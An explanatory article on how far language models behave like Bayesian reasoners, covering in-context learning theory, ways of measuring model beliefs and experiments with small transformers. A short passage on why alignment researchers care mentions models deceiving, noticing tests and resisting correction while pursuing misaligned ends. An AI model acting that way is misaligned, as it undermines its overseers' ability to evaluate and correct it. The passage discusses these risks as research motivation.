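# How far language models behave like Bayesian reasoners, and why alignment cares

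## What would it mean for a language model to be Bayesian?

A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every hypothesis and updates those probabilities with a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, when evidence arrives. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce probabilities and respond to evidence. Since at least 2021, researchers have been asking how closely these models resemble Bayesian reasoners. The answer depends a good deal on which of a model's probabilities and which kind of learning they examine.

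A language model's basic operation is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole phrase.

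A network acquires this ability in pretraining, when developers adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares this model to an author, because predicting what a character will say next requires some model of that character's beliefs and aims.

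Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the network keeps learning to predict text, but the text is now good responses to instructions. In reward-based tuning, developers score the model's own responses and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models come from a form of reward-based tuning in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct.

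In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use "in-context learning" to mean that a model picks up a task from input-output examples in its prompt. This happens while the model is in use and does not change its weights. For example, given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a capable model continues with "pain" without being told to translate into French.

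### Two coins

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The left-hand side, P(h | e), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(e | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the total probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

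A drawer holds two coins that look alike. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 30%. Someone takes one out at random, so each has a prior of 0.5, and flips it three times, getting heads, heads, tails. Coin A produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and coin B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for coin A is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67.

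What will the next flip be? A Bayesian does not settle on coin A and answer 0.8. The forecast averages over both coins in proportion to their posteriors: 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.635. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. It changes with every flip:

| Flips so far | Posterior for coin A | Forecast of heads | What came next | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 | heads | 0.60 |
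| heads | 0.73 | 0.66 | heads | 0.41 |
| heads, heads | 0.88 | 0.74 | tails | 1.34 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.67 | 0.635 | | |

The last column shows log loss, the penalty that pretraining uses. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what came next, so a forecaster who was certain and right has a loss of zero. The Bayesian gave tails a probability of only 0.26 on the third flip, so the loss there is larger than the first two losses combined. The three losses add up to 2.35, which is minus the logarithm of 0.0955, the probability that the Bayesian gave to the whole sequence before the first flip.

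KL divergence measures the extra log loss that a wrong forecast adds on average. Suppose that after heads, heads, tails a second forecaster decides that the coin must be A and gives heads a probability of 0.8. If 0.635 is the correct probability, the Bayesian expects a log loss of 0.656 on the next flip and the second forecaster should expect 0.729. The difference, 0.073, is the KL divergence of the second forecast from the correct one. A third forecaster who ignores the flips and says 0.5 adds only 0.037, about half as much. The divergence is zero only when the two forecasts agree, and it is not symmetric, so its value can change depending on which forecast is treated as correct.

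### Three claims under one name

People who call language models Bayesian may be making any of three claims. The claims are logically separate, but people often use evidence for one to argue for another.

The prediction claim is that a model's next-token probabilities equal a posterior predictive. For example, a base model that has read a description of the two coins and then "heads, heads, tails" should assign "heads" a probability of 0.635. Xie and colleagues gave the idea its general form, in which the examples in a prompt are evidence about a hidden concept they share, and the model's continuation reflects an inference about that concept. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) adopts the same form for large models. The claim concerns only behaviour. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues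 say that they do not take the models they test to be explicitly Bayesian, and ask only whether the predictions look Bayesian.

Testing even this much takes care, because Bayes' rule determines how probabilities change but not where they start. A model that began with a probability of 0.9 on coin A would forecast heads at 0.77 after the same three flips, without any mistake in updating. The forecast also depends on which hypotheses the model considers. In *BayesBench* (2026), models watch a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. The correct forecast is then (1 + heads) / (2 + flips), or 0.6 after heads, heads, tails. So 0.6, 0.635 and 0.77 are all Bayesian answers to the same evidence. An experimenter can specify the prior and the hypotheses in the prompt, but the model may not adopt them. Another approach is to test for patterns that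 any Bayesian must show whatever the prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does this with the martingale property, which requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts its holder expects to make after the next observation.

A model can also act like a Bayesian without computing like one. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, point out that many different beliefs lead to the same choice. In the two-coin example, anyone whose posterior for coin A exceeds 0.4 will bet on heads, so an observer who sees only the bet cannot tell 0.41 from 0.99. In addition to matching choices, they therefore ask that the right beliefs be present in the network's internal activity, influence the choice, and lead to it in the way decision theory prescribes.

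Under the stated-probability claim, the probabilities a model writes when asked should be coherent at any one time, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and should change over time according to Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) illustrates incoherence with an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. Because these add up to 1.1, a bettor could exploit the agent with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the agent money however things turn out. A model that follows Bayes' rule would answer 0.5 for coin A before the flips and 0.67 after them.

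A system can meet this standard by calculating explicitly. A reasoning model that writes out 0.128 / 0.191 will answer 0.67, whatever its network would have produced in one step. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule without such help and did far better once they could reason at length and run code. That success depends on the written reasoning and code as well as the network, so it gives little support to the prediction claim.

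The training claim is about changes to the weights. It treats the model before some stage of training as a prior, the training signal as evidence, and the model afterwards as a posterior. For one common recipe this is a theorem about the training objective. Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a penalty, proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, to stop the model drifting too far. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective gives each text x the probability

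new(x) = old(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for the text, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the exponential of the reward in the place of the likelihood. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text.

The theorem describes the optimum, which real training only approximates, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. The "evidence" is only the supposition that the model's output is good according to the reward, and any reward would do, including one that favours falsehoods. Marks and colleagues make a looser but more ambitious version of the claim, which is an empirical hypothesis that no theorem supports. On their account, pretraining leaves the network with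 a range of personas, characters that it can enact, and each post-training example shifts probability towards the personas that would have behaved that way. For example, if an assistant learns to insert security holes into code, that would be evidence that its character is malicious, or perhaps sarcastic.

The two-coin example shows how the training claim can hold while the prediction claim fails. Suppose a base model gives heads a probability of 0.635 and is then trained with a reward of 1 point for each correct guess of the next flip, with β set to 0.1. A guess of heads earns 0.635 points on average and a guess of tails 0.365, so the formula moves the probability of "heads" from 0.635 to 0.96. This is a correct update on the reward, but it badly overstates the chance that the coin lands heads. Wagner and Abend make the general point that a model trying to give the best answer should always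 say "heads", and will be right 63.5% of the time, whereas a model that says "heads" on 63.5% of occasions will be right only about 54% of the time. Training for good answers therefore moves token probabilities away from the probabilities of events.

### Coherence and calibration

Coherence concerns how a set of probabilities fit together, while calibration concerns how well they match what happens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that outcomes to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Filbry and colleagues call the two criteria "orthogonal", and it is easy to build a forecaster that meets either one without the other.

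A model can be coherent without being calibrated. Suppose it treats every coin as coin A, and so always assigns a probability of 0.8 to heads and 0.2 to tails. These probabilities add up to 1, and no bettor can exploit a contradiction in them. But if the coin is always coin B, heads comes up only 30% of the time, so the model's 80% predictions are badly calibrated.

A model can also be calibrated without being coherent, though this is less obvious. Suppose an experimenter picks coin A or coin B at random, tells the model which one it is, and asks in separate chats for the probability that the next flip is heads and the probability that it is tails. The model always answers 0.55 for heads. For tails, it answers 0.2 for coin A and 0.7 for coin B. Over many draws, all of these answers are calibrated, because heads comes up 55% of the time across the two coins, and tails comes up 20% of the time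 with A and 70% with B. But the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the model's add up to 0.75 for coin A and 1.25 for coin B. A test of calibration alone would not detect this error.

### Four ways to read a belief

All of these claims mention probabilities, and an experimenter has to get them from somewhere. There are four usual sources.

The most direct measure of a model's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Gupta and colleagues gave models fifty variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", took the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next words, and rescaled them to add up to 1. This method requires access to the network's output layer, which companies do not always grant. Token probabilities also reflect what people write as much as what happens. Wagner and Abend note that language models lean towards describing bananas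 as green, and that one event can have many wordings, so "heads" competes for probability with "the coin landed on heads". Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities throughout *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, but concede that these may be a poor proxy for the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

The stated probability is the number a model gives when asked, "How likely is it that this is coin A?" This method works on any chatbot, and the number refers to the event itself, regardless of wording. Wagner and Abend think it is the only sound method unless someone trains a separate estimator. But the number is itself generated text, and nothing in pretraining forces it to match what the model does elsewhere. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of simulated consumers, found that the choice probabilities a model stated clearly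 differed from those implied by its choices.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers immediately and the software samples from its unaltered probabilities, an answer's frequency over repeated samples will approach its token probability, so counting adds only noise. The two measures differ when the model reasons first. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model gives it, so the token probability reflects that one chain of thought, while the count averages over many. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) compared how well Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, could recognize a bias in flips with how well it could produce one. The model was good at rejecting biases that did not fit the 100 computer-generated flips it was shown, but it produced too many ones when asked to generate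 flips with a given bias.

The fourth source is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a quantity from the network's internal activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and, in the common version, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The meaning of the output depends on the labels used to fit the probe. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fits a probe to whether the model's first answer was correct, which yields something like confidence in an answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues fit theirs to the posterior of an ideal Bayesian, which yields a distribution over hypotheses. A probe may pick up information that the network never uses.

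These readings can disagree widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, found average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. Tran followed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, through conversations in which a user repeated a question or supplied an answer. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on. The token probability of the answer and the probe's reading often rose over the same turns, both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. Tran concludes that such measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. The probe result is the least reliable of these findings, because it did not hold up on new questions for four of the other five models.

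Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the gap between probes and answers in its own tests to a misplaced cutoff between "yes" and "no". The model's output ranked true and false items nearly as well as the probe did. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each response as a noisy measurement of a single hidden number and test whether that number predicts the model's other responses. Across sixteen questions per case, on subjects from kidney disease to the party game Werewolf, it predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder compared outputs with other outputs and did not look at activations, so their result does not contradict Tran's. It suggests that "belief" becomes a more useful word as models improve,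 at least for describing what they say and choose.

### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and a good part of it relies on knowing what a model believes. This is clearest for deception, which means conveying something one does not believe. As Smolin and Wilder observe, nobody can define or measure deception in a model without some account of the model's beliefs. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined cases where probes and answers disagreed and attributed only a few of them to deception, so a mismatch alone is not enough evidence. Bayesian updating would also make models easier to predict, though Imran and colleagues see risks in it too. A model that draws the right conclusions from faint clues is hard to test without its noticing the test, and an agent with coherent beliefs and coherent but misaligned preferences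 would pursue the wrong ends efficiently and may resist correction. If training does shift probability among characters, developers could ask in advance what a batch of examples implies about the character who would produce them, and so foresee side effects that don't appear in the examples.

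## Why might learning to predict text produce Bayesian inference?

Language models aren't programmed to use Bayes' rule, but there is reason to expect Bayesian predictions from them because pretraining minimizes log loss. If each document comes from one of many hidden sources, the forecaster with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive. The proof is short and predates today's language models, but it is much harder to say how much of the result applies to a finite network trained on real text.

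### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Suppose the world produces each training document in two steps. It picks a source θ with probability P(θ), and the source then generates a text x with probability P(x | θ). A source could be a coin, an author or a type of document. The forecaster sees only the text. Over all documents, a text x appears with the mixture probability

P(x) = Σ P(θ) × P(x | θ)

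where the sum runs over the sources. If the forecaster gives each text a probability q(x), its expected log loss is

−Σ P(x) log q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + KL(P, q)

where the sums run over all texts. The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the KL divergence of the forecaster from the mixture, and it is zero only when the two agree. The best possible forecaster therefore gives every text exactly its mixture probability.

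Pretraining asks for one token at a time. To get the best forecast of the next token, divide the mixture probability of the text with that token by the mixture probability of the text without it. The result is

P(next | text) = Σ P(θ | text) × P(next | θ, text)

which is the posterior predictive. The derivation never assumes that the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule. The updating comes out of the division.

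Suppose a million documents each record the flips of one of the two coins, picked at random from the drawer. About 95,500 of them begin with heads, heads, tails. Coin A produced 64,000 of these and coin B 31,500, so the posterior of 0.67 for coin A is its share of the documents that begin this way. The next flip is heads in 51,200 of the coin A documents and 9,450 of the coin B documents, or 63.5% of the total. A forecaster that has seen only these three flips cannot tell the documents apart, so it has to give all of them the same probability q of heads. Its average loss is −0.635 ln q − 0.365 ln(1 − q). The slope of this curve, −0.635/q + 0.365/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.635, where the loss is lowest. Training on the flips, without labels for the coins, therefore pushes a forecaster towards 0.635.

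Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make this argument for meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. They consider networks that adapt through their internal memory, much as language models do in in-context learning. They describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule", because the tokens that follow a given text in the training data are already draws from the posterior predictive. When they trained a small recurrent network on coin flips, its memory settled into a grid of states much like a running count of heads and tails, which is all a Bayesian needs to remember about a coin. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike on prediction and gambling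 tasks, and that one could approximately simulate the other.

Ortega and colleagues also bound the extra log loss from not knowing the source. The mixture gives any sequence at least P(θ) times the probability that its true source θ gives it, so the total extra loss is never more than −log P(θ). With two equally likely coins, this limit is 0.69 nats, however many flips follow. Even for a source with a prior of one in a million, it is only 13.8 nats over the whole document. An ideal predictor can therefore infer a rare task from fairly little text.

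In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues used the result to approximate Bayesian inference in practice. Exact posteriors often take too much computation to calculate, but generating artificial datasets from a prior is usually easy. They generated many datasets, hid one label in each and trained a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to predict it. The training loss equals the average KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive and the network's forecast, plus a constant. In several of their tests, the trained network was over 200 times faster than existing approximation methods. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies the same idea to sequences of tokens. Each training sequence comes from a new artificial language, so the network can lower its loss only by inferring the current language, not by memorizing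 earlier ones.

### Prompts as evidence about a hidden concept

Web documents have something like hidden sources, although they aren't fresh draws from a known prior. A document's author, topic and format usually stay the same from one sentence to the next, and a good predictor has to infer them. Xie and colleagues based their explanation of in-context learning on this observation. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian account.

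"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" models each pretraining document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The chance of each move depends only on the current state, and a latent concept sets these chances. For instance, the concept behind short biographies might make a nationality likely to follow a name, and an occupation likely to follow the nationality. Pretraining mixes documents from many concepts, so a perfect predictor must infer each document's concept from the text so far.

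A prompt made of examples is unlike a typical training document. Xie and colleagues describe a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaking off after "Marie Curie was". A biography would follow "German" with something like "physicist", whereas the prompt jumps to another person's name. Each example looks like part of a biography, but the transitions between examples look like nothing in the training data. These transitions could mislead a Bayesian predictor, because they are improbable under every concept and may happen to be slightly less improbable under a wrong one.

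Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept wins when the examples carry more information than the joins can destroy. For every rival concept, the condition is

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(join)

Each term on the left is the average evidence that one token of an example gives for the right concept over the rival, and k is the number of tokens in an example. The terms on the right are upper limits on the misleading evidence from starting an example in an unusual place and from the separator, such as a line break, between examples. Suppose each example supplies 2 units of log evidence for the right concept and the misleading evidence is at most 1.5 units. The right concept then gains at least 0.5 units per example on average. Over ten examples that adds up to at least 5 units, a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the misleading evidence could reach 2.5 units, the right concept would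 no longer be guaranteed to win, although it still might. Longer examples help because the left side grows with k while the right side stays fixed. When a rival is too similar to the right concept to satisfy the condition, its predictions are also similar, and under further assumptions the error still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The theorem shows that, with enough examples, the predictor's most probable answer will be the best one. This is weaker than the prediction claim because it doesn't cover the probability the predictor assigns to that answer. The proof also assumes that the network has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among those that produced the training data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language or show that gradient training is itself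 Bayesian updating over the weights.

To see whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset called GINC. It has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the results were:

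| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

In-context learning disappeared when the training data was not a mixture of concepts. Four-layer transformers did not improve with more examples in the prompt if they had trained on a single concept, or on random sequences containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts outside the training mixture. A Bayesian reasoner would fail there too, because it would have given those concepts a prior of zero. A Stanford AI Lab blog post therefore describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept rather than learning one from scratch.

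These experiments are good evidence that a mixture of sources can produce in-context learning. They are weaker evidence that the networks computed a posterior, since they measure only whether the top answer is right. Rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which a simple Bayesian account does not easily explain. Exact Bayesian inference would also be somewhat sensitive to order here, because the hidden state can carry over from one example to the next, but the experiment does not show how much of the change this accounts for.

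### What the ideal leaves open

The derivation describes the best possible predictor on the training distribution. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states two conditions for a network to reach it: some setting of the weights must produce the posterior predictive, and training must fully converge. Even then, the result covers only the texts that training could contain. The reason is visible when the extra loss is written out by context, as Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, do:

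extra loss = Σ P(context) × KL(posterior predictive, network's forecast)

A wrong prediction raises the average training loss in proportion to how often its context occurs, so mistakes in rare contexts barely raise it and mistakes in contexts that never occur don't raise it at all.

Some networks cannot represent the right answer. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a transformer without position information on coins of unknown bias, then showed it increasingly long runs of heads. A Bayesian would grow more confident of another head with each one. The network's forecast did not change, because its attention mechanism averages over its inputs, and the average of ten identical inputs is the same as the average of one. Ordinary language models encode position, so they avoid this problem, but every network has some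 limit on what it can represent. When Feder and Urbanke hid the structure of a source, two-layer transformers did no better than a Bayesian who ignored that structure, while eight-layer ones with more training nearly matched the ideal.

Another weakness is that low pretraining loss doesn't guarantee accurate inference on rare prompts. In the GINC results above, the LSTM had slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers but was far more accurate on prompts. (The difference between the 12- and 16-layer transformers is within the margin of error.) Prompts are so improbable under the pretraining distribution that behaviour on them barely affects the loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out more generally that models with near-zero KL divergence between them can behave very differently, and give in-context learning as one example. Müller and colleagues trained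 a transformer on graphs with a single step up or down, and found that it closely followed the exact posterior on likely data. As they made the data less likely by combining a step up with a step down, it began copying the nearest data point instead. In theory the posterior applies wherever the data have nonzero probability, but the network stopped following it well before that probability reached zero.

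Even an ideal Bayesian can predict poorly on a task outside the prior's support, meaning one that no hypothesis in the prior describes. Müller and colleagues calculate what happens to a Bayesian who believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time when the coin is in fact fair. Starting from equal priors, the Bayesian first forecasts heads at 0.45. If heads and tails come up equally often, the forecast reaches the correct value of 0.5 after about ten flips, but then keeps rising. The 60% hypothesis fits an even split slightly better than the 30% one, and this advantage compounds as the flips accumulate. After 100 flips the odds are about 800 to 1 in its favour and the forecast is almost exactly 0.6. Fixed weights of two-thirds on the 60% hypothesis and one-third on the 30% one would have kept the forecast at 0.5, but Bayes' rule updates the weights as if one of the hypotheses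 were true. After the first ten or so flips, more data therefore make the forecast less accurate while the Bayesian grows more confident in the 60% hypothesis.

Pretraining gives a language model little reason either to make the same mistake or to avoid it. An online note, *A Research Question*, considers a model trained on sequences in which a symbol appears either two-thirds or one-third of the time, then tested on sequences in which it appears half the time. An exactly even split would occur in only about one in 4,500 training sequences of 100 symbols, and practically never in sequences of 1,000, so the training loss constrains the model's behaviour less as the test sequence gets longer. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports small experiments in which transformers were less likely than exact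 Bayesian inference to put nearly all their probability on a single source, which can be an advantage when every source is wrong. The transformers could also combine familiar elements in new ways on prompts that have zero probability under the training distribution. Bayes' rule would divide by zero on these prompts, leaving the posterior undefined, so some other property of the network must explain the success.

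Such generalization can vary from one training run to another. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to separate inputs of exactly 0 from inputs of exactly 1. All of them learned the task, but their answers on inputs between 0 and 1 depended on the random seed used in training. Adding a little noise to the training inputs, which gave the values in between some probability, made their answers much more consistent.

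Large language models train on vast and varied text, which widens the prior and makes it more likely that some familiar source resembles a given prompt. But nobody knows what the sources are, and text on the web is not drawn independently and changes over time. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, because there is then no well-defined posterior predictive to imitate.

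### Bayesian with some prior

If nobody knows the prior, a defender of the prediction claim can explain away any result by choosing a prior that fits it. Cognitive scientists have had the same argument about human reasoning. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) quotes Bowers and Davis's complaint that there are "too many arbitrary ways" to change a Bayesian theory's priors and likelihoods after the fact, so the theory can fit almost any pattern of results.

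Every consistent sequence predictor is Bayesian with some prior. Suppose a forecaster gives the first flip of a coin even odds and then always gives 0.9 to the opposite of the last result. These predictions resemble the gambler's fallacy, but they are also exactly Bayesian under a prior that favors alternating flips. To construct this prior for three flips, we can treat each complete sequence as a separate hypothesis and set its prior to the probability that the forecaster gives it. Heads-tails-heads gets 0.405, heads-heads-tails gets 0.045, and so on. When the first flip comes up heads, Bayes' rule eliminates every sequence that starts with tails. The remaining sequences have a total prior of 0.5, of which 0.45 belongs to those that continue with tails, so the posterior predictive probability of tails is 0.9, the same as the forecaster's. The same construction works for any forecaster whose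 predictions add up to 1, including a language model with arbitrary weights.

One remedy is to fix the prior before looking at the results. Feder and Urbanke can do this because they generate their own training data, and they call the resulting Bayesian predictor a "falsifiable reference". For example, they calculated that scrambling the token labels of one source should raise a transformer's long-run loss by 2.24 bits per token, and they measured 2.31. This method can't be used for a model trained on the web, because nobody can write down its prior.

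One can instead restrict the hypotheses without naming them. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes add the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. De Finetti's theorem makes this a natural choice. Under mild conditions, a forecaster treats an indefinitely long series of observations as exchangeable if and only if its forecasts are those of a Bayesian who thinks that some fixed but unknown source generates each observation independently. The believer in alternating coins violates exchangeability by giving heads, tails, heads nine times the probability of heads, heads, tails. The two-coin Bayesian gives both sequences the same probability, 0.0955.

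The version of the martingale property that Falck and colleagues test also follows from exchangeability. An exchangeable forecaster must give tails the same probability on each of the next two flips before seeing either. A forecaster who expects each flip to differ from the last with probability 0.9 violates this. After one head, that forecaster gives tails a probability of 0.9 on the next flip and 0.18 on the one after.

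A model can fail this test while following Bayes' rule perfectly if the order of the data matters. For example, a model that assigns some probability to the coins having been swapped halfway through should give recent flips more weight. Ordinary language is not exchangeable either. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) use de Finetti's theorem to argue that language models infer a document's topic, but they concede that the exchangeability assumption is false for syntax. The test is most informative when the order is irrelevant by design. Falck and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which a model fills in the results of patients who have not yet been treated. If its forecast for a patient depends on whether it generates that patient's result first or last, the trial's statisticians cannot use the forecast, even if some prior could explain the difference.

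## Do transformers trained on known data sources compute the right posterior?

Nobody can write down the prior of a model trained on web text, so researchers who want an exact test make the training data themselves. They choose a prior over sources, generate sequences from it, train a small transformer on them from scratch, and compare its forecasts with the exact Bayesian answer. The transformers get no post-training, and the researchers read the forecasts directly from the network's output.

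### Matching the exact answer

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, gave transformers regression problems. Each example in the prompt pairs ten input numbers with one output. The source computes the output by multiplying each input by its own hidden coefficient and adding the results. The transformer must predict the output for a new set of inputs. Training minimizes squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive.

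In one test, the first coefficient was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose the first input is 0.5, the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9, and the output is 3. Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.73 that the first coefficient is 3. The best estimate of that coefficient is 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 3, or about 1.4, which is not a value it can take.

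A 12-layer transformer with a width of 256 (the number of values it carries for each token) produced the same compromises. Panwar and colleagues took its predictions on 20 inputs after each prompt and solved for the coefficients that the predictions implied. These nearly matched the Bayesian estimates at every prompt length. A network that first identified the type of problem and then solved it would not produce such averaged coefficients. The network's biases also came from its training data. Given few examples from a curve made of waves, it favoured low frequencies only if they had been more common in training.

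A network can match the posterior mean and still have the wrong amount of uncertainty. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured uncertainty in bits of entropy, where a fair coin flip has one bit. In one task, the network sees pairs from a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols and must predict the partner of a new symbol. After 12 pairs, eight possible partners remain, each with probability 1/8, so the correct entropy is 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many to memorize. The entropy of a 6-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

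Another task used hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. The probabilities that governed each sequence were new, but the prompt listed them at the start, so the network had to track the hidden state without working out the rules. Agarwal and colleagues report an average error of 0.000075 bits for a transformer with 2.68 million parameters. Yet the transformer in their comparison of architectures, which was almost the same size, had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, although both errors are far below those of the networks that failed:

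| Network | Error on mappings | Error on hidden Markov models | Accuracy at recalling a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance |

Mamba is a recurrent network that adjusts what it keeps in memory according to the input. The feedforward network receives the whole sequence as one flat input. The ideal forecast was the same for all four networks, so the differences in their results come from what each could represent and learn. An LSTM can keep a list of the partners already taken, but in these runs it did not learn to update a belief about a changing state. Agarwal and colleagues note that better initialization or tuning might narrow the gaps.

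A transformer can also match the posterior closely on sequences of the training length while using a method that works poorly on longer ones. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer without attention in its top two layers, its error was 0.0016 bits over the 20 steps used in training. Over 50 steps it rose to 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full transformer. *Universal priors* (2026) also tests longer sequences, using a transformer that closely matched the exact Bayesian estimates on its training distribution. At other lengths, its output resembled Bayesian inference with the likelihood raised to a power α. If α were one half, 20 observations would count as only 10.

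*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports high predictive accuracy on simple sources for 45 transformers with just 4,051 parameters each. However, the experimenters kept the version of each network that came closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities during training, so the match looks somewhat better than it would with ordinary training.

### Which prior does the network learn?

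In most of these experiments, every training sequence had a new source. Real training data contain a limited set of tasks, so there are two candidates for the correct prior. Suppose a mint makes coins of every possible bias in equal numbers, but a network trains only on coins A and B from the earlier example. After five heads in ten flips, a Bayesian who considers only A and B gives the next flip a 0.40 probability of heads. A Bayesian who considers every coin the mint could make gives it 0.50. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the memorizing predictor and the second the generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, because every training sequence comes from A or B, but it does worse on other coins from the mint.

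In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether a transformer learns the memorizing or the generalizing predictor. They used noisy regression problems with eight hidden coefficients and up to 16 examples, and varied the number of distinct problems in training. When trained on up to about 64 problems, an 8-layer transformer of width 128 behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new problems. As the number grew, it moved away from the memorizing predictor and did much better on them. With tens of thousands, it matched ridge regression, the generalizing predictor for this task.

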